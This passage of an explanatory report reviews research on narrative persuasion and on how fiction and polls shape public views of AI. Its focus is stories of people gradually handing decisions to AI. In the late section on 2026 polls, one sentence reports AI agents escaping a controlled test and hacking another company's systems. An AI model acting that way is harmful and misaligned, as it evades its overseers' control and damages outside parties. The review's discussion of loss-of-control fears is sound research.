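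### The size of the effect

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Because the studies ask different questions, researchers express each effect in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 SD means that the average person who saw a story agrees with its message more strongly than about 62% of people who didn't.

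*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television series and radio dramas, covering 24,380 people in 12 countries. In 63 of the experiments, people were randomly assigned to get either the story or an unrelated message or nothing. The stories shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.32, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. Dramas made purely to entertain had about as much effect as those that governments and charities had commissioned to persuade. Effects were smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories or online, so the averages probably overstate the effect of watching a film at home.

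An older analysis that covered more than film and broadcasting found similar effects. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched the story and 0.19 with matching attitudes. With groups of equal size, these correspond to about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations.

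Stories have a much smaller advantage over other ways of making the same point. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference across 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, also drew on 14 studies and put the advantage of stories at 0.14 SD immediately afterwards. Statistics are an especially strong alternative. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 earlier reviews and found mixed evidence on whether stories persuade better than statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* proposes one explanation, that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on reasoning, which suits statistics, whereas intentions depend more on feeling, which suits stories.

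Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them. A government report on automation might persuade its readers as well as *WALL-E* persuades its viewers, but few families would choose to read it.

Many of the best-known delegation stories are in print, and the evidence on print is contradictory. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a significant effect for audio and video but not for printed stories. Oschatz and Marker found the opposite tendency. In their analysis, stories had an immediate advantage of 0.23 SD in print and 0.08 SD in audio or video, though the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Rahmani and colleagues excluded print.

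### How long it lasts

The advantage of stories over other messages doesn't seem to fade quickly. Oschatz and Marker found that it was 0.16 standard deviations (SD) at follow-ups between one day and six months later, about the same as at the start. But the advantage would also stay the same if both kinds of message had lost equal amounts of their effect. Twelve of the 14 studies were about health. For fiction alone, the later advantage was only 0.08 SD, and the margin of error just included zero.

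Rahmani and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they compared people who had seen a story with people who had seen nothing relevant. The effects were similar whether researchers measured them immediately or after a delay, and in some studies they lasted months or even years. But researchers don't follow up every experiment, and the ones they do follow up may have used longer or more powerful dramas.

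### Transportation

The most studied explanation is *transportation*, a reader's or viewer's absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings are focused on the story's events. An absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with facts that contradict the story and has little desire to dispute it. The reader may also grow attached to the characters and adopt their views, and the events may leave an impression somewhat like that of real experience.

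Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 questions, including whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed half gave higher estimates of how often such stabbings happen. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though this difference was less certain. The account did not directly discuss either issue.

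Half the students had been told that the account came from a newspaper, and the other half that it was a short story from a literary magazine. The label did not affect how absorbed they were and hardly affected their beliefs. These results suggest that a story can influence people who know it is invented, not only those who treat it as a historical record, as Yudkowsky complained people do with films.

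In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the text and circled anything that seemed false. On average, the less absorbed readers circled about eleven passages and the more absorbed readers about four. This fits the idea that absorption makes readers less inclined to argue with the text.

People who already think the world is violent might find a murder story more gripping, so absorbed readers may have held the story's beliefs before they read it. Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became. A stronger test is to change how absorbed readers are and see whether their beliefs change too. In the second experiment, Green and Brock tried to reduce absorption by telling some readers to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, but those readers got caught up in the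 murder anyway. The fourth experiment had 258 participants and used a tamer story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. This time, the instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the story.

Transportation may explain only a small part of a story's effect. Oschatz and Marker estimated that it contributed about 0.01 SD to the advantage of stories over other messages immediately after exposure, and they detected no contribution at later follow-ups. Only seven of their studies had measured absorption or attachment to characters, so the estimate is uncertain.

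### Cultivation and ease of recall

*Cultivation* is the shaping of beliefs by long exposure to the same kind of media. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed the idea from studies of television violence that he began in the late 1960s. Crime is far more common on television than in most people's lives, so he expected heavy viewers to see the world as more dangerous than it is. According to the theory, this takes many programmes that repeat the same lesson, whatever their plots.

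Researchers can't run an experiment in which people watch television for thirty years, so the evidence on its long-term effect on beliefs comes mostly from surveys that compare heavy viewers with light ones. The correlation between viewing and beliefs is weak, averaging about 0.09 in Morgan and Shanahan's 1997 review of two decades of this research. It is also hard to interpret, since fear may lead people to stay at home and watch more television.

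A single story could affect people's estimates of risk by giving them an example that is easy to recall, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Readers who were more absorbed in the story in Green and Brock's study gave higher estimates of stabbings, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how easily the murder came to mind.

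Better evidence comes from experiments in which people imagine an event happening to them. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some homeowners to picture themselves using cable television, which was then new, and told others about its benefits. Those who had pictured it were later more likely to subscribe. But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, they thought it less likely than students who hadn't tried to imagine it. They seem to have taken their difficulty in imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

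### Psychological closeness

*Psychological closeness* is how near a risk feels to a person's own life. A danger can seem remote because it lies decades ahead, would happen in another country, would affect strangers or looks unlikely. People think about remote dangers abstractly, and researchers have long hoped that making these dangers feel closer would persuade people to act.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a program that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances. A language model then writes an opening in which an imagined event reaches them, predicts how it would affect them and sketches a plot. The participant continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the model suggests a few words whenever they pause. Participants accepted about one in six suggestions.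 They wrote about the feelings themselves and used the model mostly for physical detail.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. In both experiments, some people were randomly assigned to read an expert-written story on the subject instead, and others to use the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In the table below, the last row for each outcome is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting one reported difference from the other.

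| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness: own story against expert's story | 0.36 SD | 0.38 SD |
| Closeness: own story against irrelevant writing | 0.80 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Closeness: expert's story against irrelevant writing | about 0.44 SD | about 0.52 SD |
| Policy attitudes: own story against expert's story | 0.16 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Policy attitudes: own story against irrelevant writing | 0.10 SD (not significant) | 0.67 SD |
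| Policy attitudes: expert's story against irrelevant writing | about −0.06 SD | about 0.13 SD |

When people wrote about themselves, both issues came to feel closer to them, by nearly the same amount. Their views on satellite policy changed considerably, but their views on science funding hardly changed. The expert-written stories, which are more like ordinary fiction, also made the issues feel closer, but they seem to have had little effect on policy attitudes in either experiment.

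Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results for the two subjects differed because fewer people had settled opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on it. Within the science experiment, too, the people who changed their attitudes were those who had known little about the subject. But the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. They measured attitudes to science funding with only two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the respondent over the past decade, and a story about future cuts gives people little reason to change their answer.

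Closeness predicted policy attitudes better than transportation did. When the researchers combined the two experiments and compared the program with the expert-written stories, closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD of the change in attitudes. Another 0.05 SD came from closeness increasing transportation, and transportation by itself contributed nothing. This doesn't prove that closeness caused the change, because people reported their closeness and attitudes in the same sitting, right after writing. The two concepts also overlap, since one of Green and Brock's transportation questions is whether the events are relevant to the reader's everyday life.

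A similar attempt with climate change failed to change what people supported. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or AI-written letters describing the same futures. Some letters were written as if by an unnamed person, and others as if by the parent's own child, using details the parent had provided. The letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than those from a stranger.

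The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when they came from a stranger and 0.30 when they came from the child. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and treat the result with caution. They suspect that setting two vivid futures side by side made the better one look harder to reach.

The analysis included only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures. That left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so parents probably gave up on the letters more often, and those who stayed may have differed from the report's readers. The letters also barely changed the measures of psychological distance, so the trial can't show what would happen if climate change felt closer. Parents received a finished letter about somebody else's life in 2050, whereas Ashkinaze's participants worked out for themselves how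 they would pay for dinner during a satellite failure. Many people also already see climate change as real and near, so a letter has less to change.

### Dystopias and radical action

A story can also change which responses to a threat people consider justified. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with dystopian fiction, which is set in oppressive or ruined societies. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence that it reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence politics, although many critics expect gloomy fiction to make people cynical or passive.

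This effect may depend on the plot. In popular dystopias such as *The Hunger Games*, a heroine fights a cruel government, so her violence looks justified to readers. A dystopia without an oppressor might lead them to a different conclusion.

### What the routes predict for delegation stories

No participant in these experiments read a story about handing decisions to AI, so the predictions here are inferences. Such stories usually have no villain and little spectacle, but their early events resemble daily life.

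Delegation stories are probably strongest in their closeness to readers' lives. Few people expect to fight a robot, but many have accepted a free trial, as Aurora does in "With Folded Hands", or followed directions from a device, as the workers in *Manna* do. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the comments on what had worked described noticing a dependence that the commenter had overlooked, often on card payments. A delegation story could lead readers to notice how many decisions they already leave to software.

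That might not affect their politics. The expert-written stories in the table made issues feel closer but did little to change policy attitudes, and a published novel can't be tailored to each reader's job and family. Some of Ashkinaze's participants said they became so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A reader of *Manna* might resolve to rely less on a phone and form no opinion about who should own the machines, although the restaurant workers in the book could not have saved themselves by changing their own habits.

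A story's effect could depend on whether its audience already has opinions about the subject. AI is constantly in the news, so many people have views about it that one story is unlikely to shift, as with science funding. Fewer people have thought about losing influence to AI through a series of convenient choices, and they may be as open to persuasion on that question as people were about satellites.

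The prediction for transportation is less favourable. Green and Brock rewrote "Murder at the Mall" so that a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl a fit of giggles and nobody dies. In a test with 38 students, average absorption fell from 74 to 62 on a scale from 15 to 105. A plot in which people gradually stop making decisions could also be less absorbing, and perhaps this is why Forster added a forbidden climb to the surface and Williamson a secret weapon. Realism may help make up for a lack of action. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed. But if absorption makes people overlook false notes, readers who want to learn about real AI may miss the weak steps in a story's account of how people lose control.

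Revolt stories are easier to recall than delegation stories, because a metal skeleton with a gun is easier to picture than a society that has lost the ability to check its machines. A reader who can't picture that loss may even conclude that it won't happen, as the students did with the inflamed liver. Concrete scenes, such as the humanoids taking away Aurora's stove, should work better than a general description of lost influence. Cultivation would also favour revolt stories, at least among filmgoers, who seldom see delegation stories and so can't absorb their lesson through repetition.

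Delegation stories seem less likely than other dystopias to make violence look justified, since they rarely include anyone to overthrow. They might discourage readers instead. Underhill and Sledge try to destroy the humanoids and fail, and a reader could conclude that resistance is pointless once people depend on the machines. Jones and Paris found that dystopias don't reduce people's sense of political influence, which is some reason to doubt this, but their finding may not hold for stories in which nobody successfully fights back.

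## How much of the public's picture of AI comes from fiction?

Some researchers interview people about the future and note when films come up. Others survey large numbers of people and check whether those who watch a lot of science fiction think differently about AI. Nearly all the evidence concerns science fiction in general, and the films people mention are mostly about hostile machines. Stories about handing decisions to AI come up only occasionally.

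### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, analysed interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone with a job in IT. Thirty of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The other thirty, with different students, took place between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction.

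The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. This separated what students could imagine from what they expected, since a person can describe a robot war in detail without believing it will happen.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Many thought of *Terminator* first when they imagined a bad future, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a well-known title in place of a description. One student, asked about a bad future, answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students who had never watched these films knew the plots from jokes, conversations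 and the internet.

Only eight students denied that science fiction had influenced them, and seven of those eight (88%) had mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people who feel unaffected by science fiction may still draw on it. But 43 of the other 52 students (83%) had also mentioned it unprompted, so a mention doesn't distinguish the students who denied an influence from those who didn't. The eight may have been wrong about themselves, or a mention may be a poor sign of influence. People often use a film as shorthand because they expect the listener to know it, and they can do this without having learned anything about the subject from the film.

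Few students took the films at face value. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it completely unrealistic. Most of the others said it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to hold an audience. A few found the films so negative that they became more hopeful about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

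Fiction had only a modest, indirect effect on what these interviewees expected, but it seems to have had a larger effect on what they could imagine.

### The imagination gap

The students described bad futures far more easily than good ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call an *imagination gap*. The bad futures had plots, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people nobody needed any more, while the good futures were mostly short and vague, such as better healthcare and more safety in every country. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the opposite because they wanted to stay optimistic, which Vicsek and Pinter suspect involved a little wishful thinking.

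Vicsek and Pinter think the students lacked stories about good futures to borrow from. Stories about bad futures supply ready-made characters and turning points, but the only films that students cited for a good future were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and they rarely cited those. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it. A contented society may be hard to describe, whatever a person has read or watched. Interviewing people who know Banks's Culture novels well would help test the explanation, since they have a detailed good future to borrow.

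When the students imagined good futures, by far the most common theme was ease. They described robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes, and houses that carry out commands. One student expected that time-consuming tasks "would obviously be delegated to them". In the delegation story "With Folded Hands", Underhill's household has much the same ease on its first evening with a humanoid.

The bad futures were usually a century or more away and full of conscious machines, while the good ones were close to the present and full of gadgets. A story about handing decisions to AI would connect the two, and one student came close to telling one. In her bad future, robots do everything for people, who are no longer useful and sit at home all day "like in WALL-E". Cave and Dihal call this fear obsolescence. She didn't mention people losing the ability to make decisions or to take them back.

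Vicsek and Pinter think the imagination gap is politically dangerous because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to argue for one, and may end up adapting to whatever technology companies produce. They recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Chubb and colleagues (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, had already interviewed experts who complained that popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. One expert observed that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. Vicsek and Pinter read that work as a call for more realistic stories, whereas they want more ambitious hopeful ones. Delegation stories would do more to meet the call for realism.

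### When a danger sounds like a film

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI *because* it resembles a film. This is an inference, though it fits what the students said, since most of them treated film-like scenarios as exaggerated or put them centuries away. Researchers could test it by describing the same risk to two groups, mentioning a film to only one of them, and comparing how seriously each group took the risk.

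News reports do link AI risk to fiction. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, an article about an opinion poll, calls a rogue AI that destroys civilisation "the Hollywood scenario", which a reader could easily take as a reason not to worry. A reference to fiction can also make the risk seem more urgent. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe the danger that AI could escape human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern.

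This problem should be smaller for a slow loss of control, because few people know a film about it. It also means that nobody can explain the risk by naming a film, as students did with *The Matrix*. *WALL-E* is the obvious candidate, but its passengers are funny and get home safely.

### From films to first-hand experience

Many students in the first group, from 2021 and 2022, had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri, and some didn't count that as real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. By 2024 and 2025, when the second group took part, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they based more of their expectations on that experience. They talked more than the first group about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

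Students in the first group often assumed that AI would not produce anything truly creative for a long time, if ever. That assumption had largely disappeared from the later interviews, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

Some students thought that using AI exposed the films' exaggerations, but others wondered what might come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. Many still found it hard to imagine good futures. The comparison is limited because it involves two different groups of 30 people, and news coverage of AI changed along with the technology over the same years.

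Interviews like these can show how people use films when they talk about AI, but a small group of students in one city can't represent the public. Larger surveys can be more representative, although the main ones on science fiction and AI date from 2020, when hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot.

### What came to mind in 2020

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) is based on a survey that the research organisation NORC ran in March 2020 with a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the study. One question was what first came to mind when people thought about artificial intelligence.

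Almost half of respondents (48%) gave a general answer about science or technology, most often robots. Another 13% mentioned a danger, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% mentioned a benefit. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *Terminator* or its computer, Skynet.

Science fiction came up in 83% of the interviews in Budapest but in only 11% of these answers. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. The Americans typed a few words into a box, whereas the students talked for at least half an hour and had to imagine the worst future they could. The choice of method can therefore make fiction look central or marginal. The 11% may also be too low, because some of the 554 people who mentioned robots may have been picturing one from a film.

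### Do keen viewers think differently?

Brewer and colleagues also asked how often people watched science fiction films and programmes. They measured support for AI with questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. NORC questioned 1,205 of the same people again in the autumn, so the researchers could see whose views had changed.

Watching science fiction had no clear overall relationship with support for AI in March, and it didn't predict how support changed over the next six months. Keen viewers were more likely to name a science-fiction example when asked about AI, but people who named one were no more or less supportive than anyone else. The University of Delaware first publicised the survey in 2020 under the headline *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views of AI technology*, but the later analysis supports only a much weaker version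 of that claim.

A weaker claim is that viewing seemed to matter in combination with other habits. The figures below are the researchers' model's predictions of support for AI in the autumn, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

| Group | Comparison | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly follow technology news | Keen viewers against non-viewers | 2.89 against 2.30 |
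| Hardly follow technology news | Keen viewers against non-viewers | 2.40 against 2.33 |
| Keen viewers | Often discuss technology against never | 1.77 against 2.65 |
| Non-viewers | Often discuss technology against never | 2.48 against 2.59 |

Keen viewers became more favourable to AI if they followed the news, and less favourable if they talked about technology a lot. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI was mostly positive at the time and made the friendly machines in films seem more believable, while conversations may have focused on the frightening ones, but they didn't measure what people talked about. Together, these combined effects explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later views, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

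A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 produced a clearer result, but about two technologies that don't exist yet, *mind uploading* (copying a human mind into a computer) and *terraforming* (making another planet fit for people to live on). Keen viewers of science fiction supported both more than other people did, and those who felt more absorbed in science fiction thought both more likely to arrive. Films and programmes often show these technologies going horribly wrong, with uploaded minds imprisoned as servants, for example, so liking stories about a dangerous invention evidently doesn't stop people from wanting it.

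Keen viewers are more favorable to some technologies and less favorable to others. In a 2018 study of attitudes to killer robots, Young and Carpenter found that keen viewers had more reservations about robotics. None of these surveys separated stories about handing decisions to AI from stories about AI revolting, so a frequent viewer of *WALL-E* counted the same as a frequent viewer of *Terminator*.

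### Does it matter whether fiction seems realistic?

In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans whether films, television and games showed AI realistically (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin, funded the study. The table compares the share of people who thought AI could do each thing among the 455 who found fictional AI realistic and the 175 who didn't. It leaves out those without a clear opinion. The percentages were calculated from the counts in the paper.

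| AI could... | Fiction is realistic | Fiction is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

Nader and colleagues report that people who found the portrayals realistic were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover, and less likely to mention jobs or surveillance. They propose that films tend to show apocalypses while the news tends to cover economics. But the evidence for the takeover result is weak, because if these two groups are compared on their own, chance would produce a gap of 5 points or more about one time in five. The evidence for the differences on jobs and surveillance is much stronger.

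People who found the films realistic were also more optimistic about AI. Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic, 83% of those who found the films realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world.

The survey contains one small piece of evidence about a delegation story. People rated how positively 15 films, series and games portrayed AI, and *WALL-E* ranked as the most positive. About 46% called its portrayal positive, 9% called it negative, and most of the rest called it mixed. Respondents may have been thinking of the robot hero rather than the passengers. If so, people can enjoy a delegation story without taking it as a warning.

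### Why a correlation can't settle the question

Even if a survey did find that people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI, it would not show whether the films caused the fear. The fear may have come first, as with television and fear of crime, and anyone who already believes that machines will take over has a reason to call *Terminator* realistic.

Something else, such as age, could also affect both viewing and fear. In an invented example, 60 of 100 younger people and 20 of 100 older people watch a lot of science fiction. In each age group, the share who are afraid of AI is the same however much science fiction they watch, at 30% of the younger people and 60% of the older people.

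| | Younger | Older | Afraid of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen viewers | 60 | 20 | 18 + 12 = 30 out of 80 (37.5%) |
| Others | 40 | 80 | 12 + 48 = 60 out of 120 (50%) |

Age differences could make keen viewers look much less afraid of AI even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people of the same age, and Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, income, politics and several other differences. They also measured viewing before the change in attitudes, which makes it less likely that the attitudes caused the viewing. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. For instance, a lifelong enthusiasm for gadgets could lead someone to watch *Star Trek* and also to warm to AI over the summer.

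The lack of an overall correlation doesn't prove that fiction has no effect. Some films may frighten people and others may reassure them, and a question about science fiction in general would average the two effects. A survey also compares keen viewers with people who watch little, but people can know the stories without watching them, like the student who knew *Terminator* without having seen it. If nearly everyone picks up the same plots from jokes and headlines, fiction could affect the whole public while keen viewers and non-viewers give the same answers. This is a general difficulty with testing cultivation, the slow effect of long exposure to similar stories.

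### Is a slow loss of control among people's fears?

Another approach is to compare people's fears about AI with the plots of fiction. If films determined those fears, a robot takeover should rank first among them.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) provides an early baseline from Britain. The survey presented a representative sample of adults with Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears about AI. Only two of the eight, AI that makes life easier and AI that extends life, aroused more excitement than concern. Obsolescence, the fear paired with an easier life, did not. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed.

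In the American survey by Nader and colleagues a year later, 51% of respondents thought AI could replace human jobs, 44% thought it could surveil people, and 19% thought it could take over the world. More respondents were optimistic about the future of AI (49%) than pessimistic (20%).

That mood has clearly reversed. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 39% were negative about AI's effect on society and only 11% were positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The questions differ, so the figures don't measure the exact size of the change. A separate American study, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found no improvement in views of AI science between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using the technology. People worried most that AI would have unintended consequences,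 which is also how most delegation stories go wrong.

People in Britain seem no more positive about AI. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports research by King's College London in which 41% of people were afraid of AI and 48% said they would rather avoid it. Their worries were mainly economic. Some 57% expected widespread unemployment, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest, as it does in Vonnegut's *Player Piano*.

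In the poll most relevant to delegation, which Anthropic commissioned, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The Decoder gives the following figures for their fears.

| Fear | Share of people |
|---|---|
| AI will take jobs | 64% |
| People will lose the ability to think for themselves | 56% |
| AI will spread misinformation | 52% |
| A rogue AI will destroy civilisation | 27% |

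A rogue AI is the plot people know best, but it came last among the fears in the poll. Losing the ability to think for oneself came second, although few popular films are about it. Stories about handing decisions to AI therefore include a fear that many people already have, and most of them probably didn't get it from fiction. Anthropic traces these fears to earlier technologies such as smartphones and social media.

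The fear doesn't match people's own dependence, though. Of the 56% who worried about it, only about one in five said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of the 44% who weren't worried. In a group of 100 people, roughly 11 would be worried and dependent and 15 would be dependent but not worried, so most of the people who already rely on AI don't fear doing so. Perhaps worried people avoid AI, or perhaps those who rely on it have found that it does them no harm, or have become complacent, like Vashti.

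The same poll gives mixed support to the idea that people hand over a task once a machine does it better. About 75% of respondents thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even in the tasks they thought it did best. The more capable they thought AI was, the more willing they were to accept its help, so their resistance may weaken as the systems improve. They were also answering as individuals, and employees may not get to choose if their company adopts AI.

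Losing one's own ability to think is different from a society losing control of its decisions. In an October 2025 survey, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). One was that people would hand more and more control to AI, including major decisions that affect millions. It scored between 2.5 and 2.7. Respondents took it seriously, but they were more concerned about job losses (2.8), governments using AI to control people (3.05), scams (3.11) and misinformation such as faked videos (3.2). With only 403 respondents, the smaller differences may not be reliable.

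Larger polls in the autumn of 2026 found great concern about control of AI, but the pollsters didn't ask how people thought they might lose that control. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ortutay and Sanders also report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. A person who imagines Skynet and a person who imagines "The Evitable Conflict" would both support keeping AI under human control, so this result can't show which danger respondents had in mind.

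In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) notes that respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm each other.

That 73% is not directly comparable with the 27% who feared a rogue AI less than a year before, because Quinnipiac asked about any threat to human survival, and people can be concerned about a danger without counting it among their main fears. Real events may also have raised the figure. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that leading AI companies were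 calling for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

In 2020, people who feared losing control of AI had little besides fiction to help them picture it. By late 2026 they could point to a news report, although the incident it described looked more like the start of a story about AI revolting than one about people handing decisions to it. Pollsters have asked whether people fear depending on AI, losing their jobs to it or dying because of it. In the polls described here, they did not ask whether people expected to be able to take a decision back after handing it to AI.

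## What happened when researchers tested stories and warnings about AI on people?

Experiments can come closer than surveys to showing whether films make people afraid of AI, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. But most participants in experiments about AI saw very little, usually a list of film titles, a picture or a few sentences. Only one of the experiments below used a complete film, and none used a story in which people lose control by handing decisions to AI.

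### Reminders of films

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They published the results in a 2018 paper, which they summarised on Good Authority, a politics site.

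The researchers varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample got the list before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half got it afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter reported in a blog post about survey results that support for a ban campaign also stayed the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". The test of the reminder had about 500 people in each half, which gave it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 SD, so it could easily have missed one of 0.1 SD. A list of titles may also add little for people who already think of *Terminator* when the subject comes up, as many of the Budapest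 students did.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and this difference was larger among those who had received the list first. Researchers randomized the order of the questions but not what people had watched, so the first result is only a correlation. The second is better evidence that films affect opinion, but it depends on the small group of keen viewers. If they made up a fifth of the sample, each half would contain about 100 of them, and the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

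When people explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons for not leaving decisions about killing to machines, and few mentioned science fiction.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used pictures from films instead of titles. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that also measured science-fiction viewing. Everyone read a short definition of AI, along with a randomly assigned text. This was a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see pictures of voice assistants from Amazon and Apple, two real household-style robots, two film villains (a Terminator, shown with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films), or no picture.

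Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. The pictures had no detectable effect by themselves, but the sentences had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning, though neither group differed reliably from the 2.50 average of people who read no sentence. The paper reports the difference between the hopeful and warning groups as 0.17 standard deviations, but its averages imply nearly 0.2.

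Words and pictures did have an effect in combination. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with the voice assistants. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may need a matching text to know what to conclude from a picture. The gap of 0.48 is more than half a standard deviation, but chance probably enlarged it, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each. The combined effect explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

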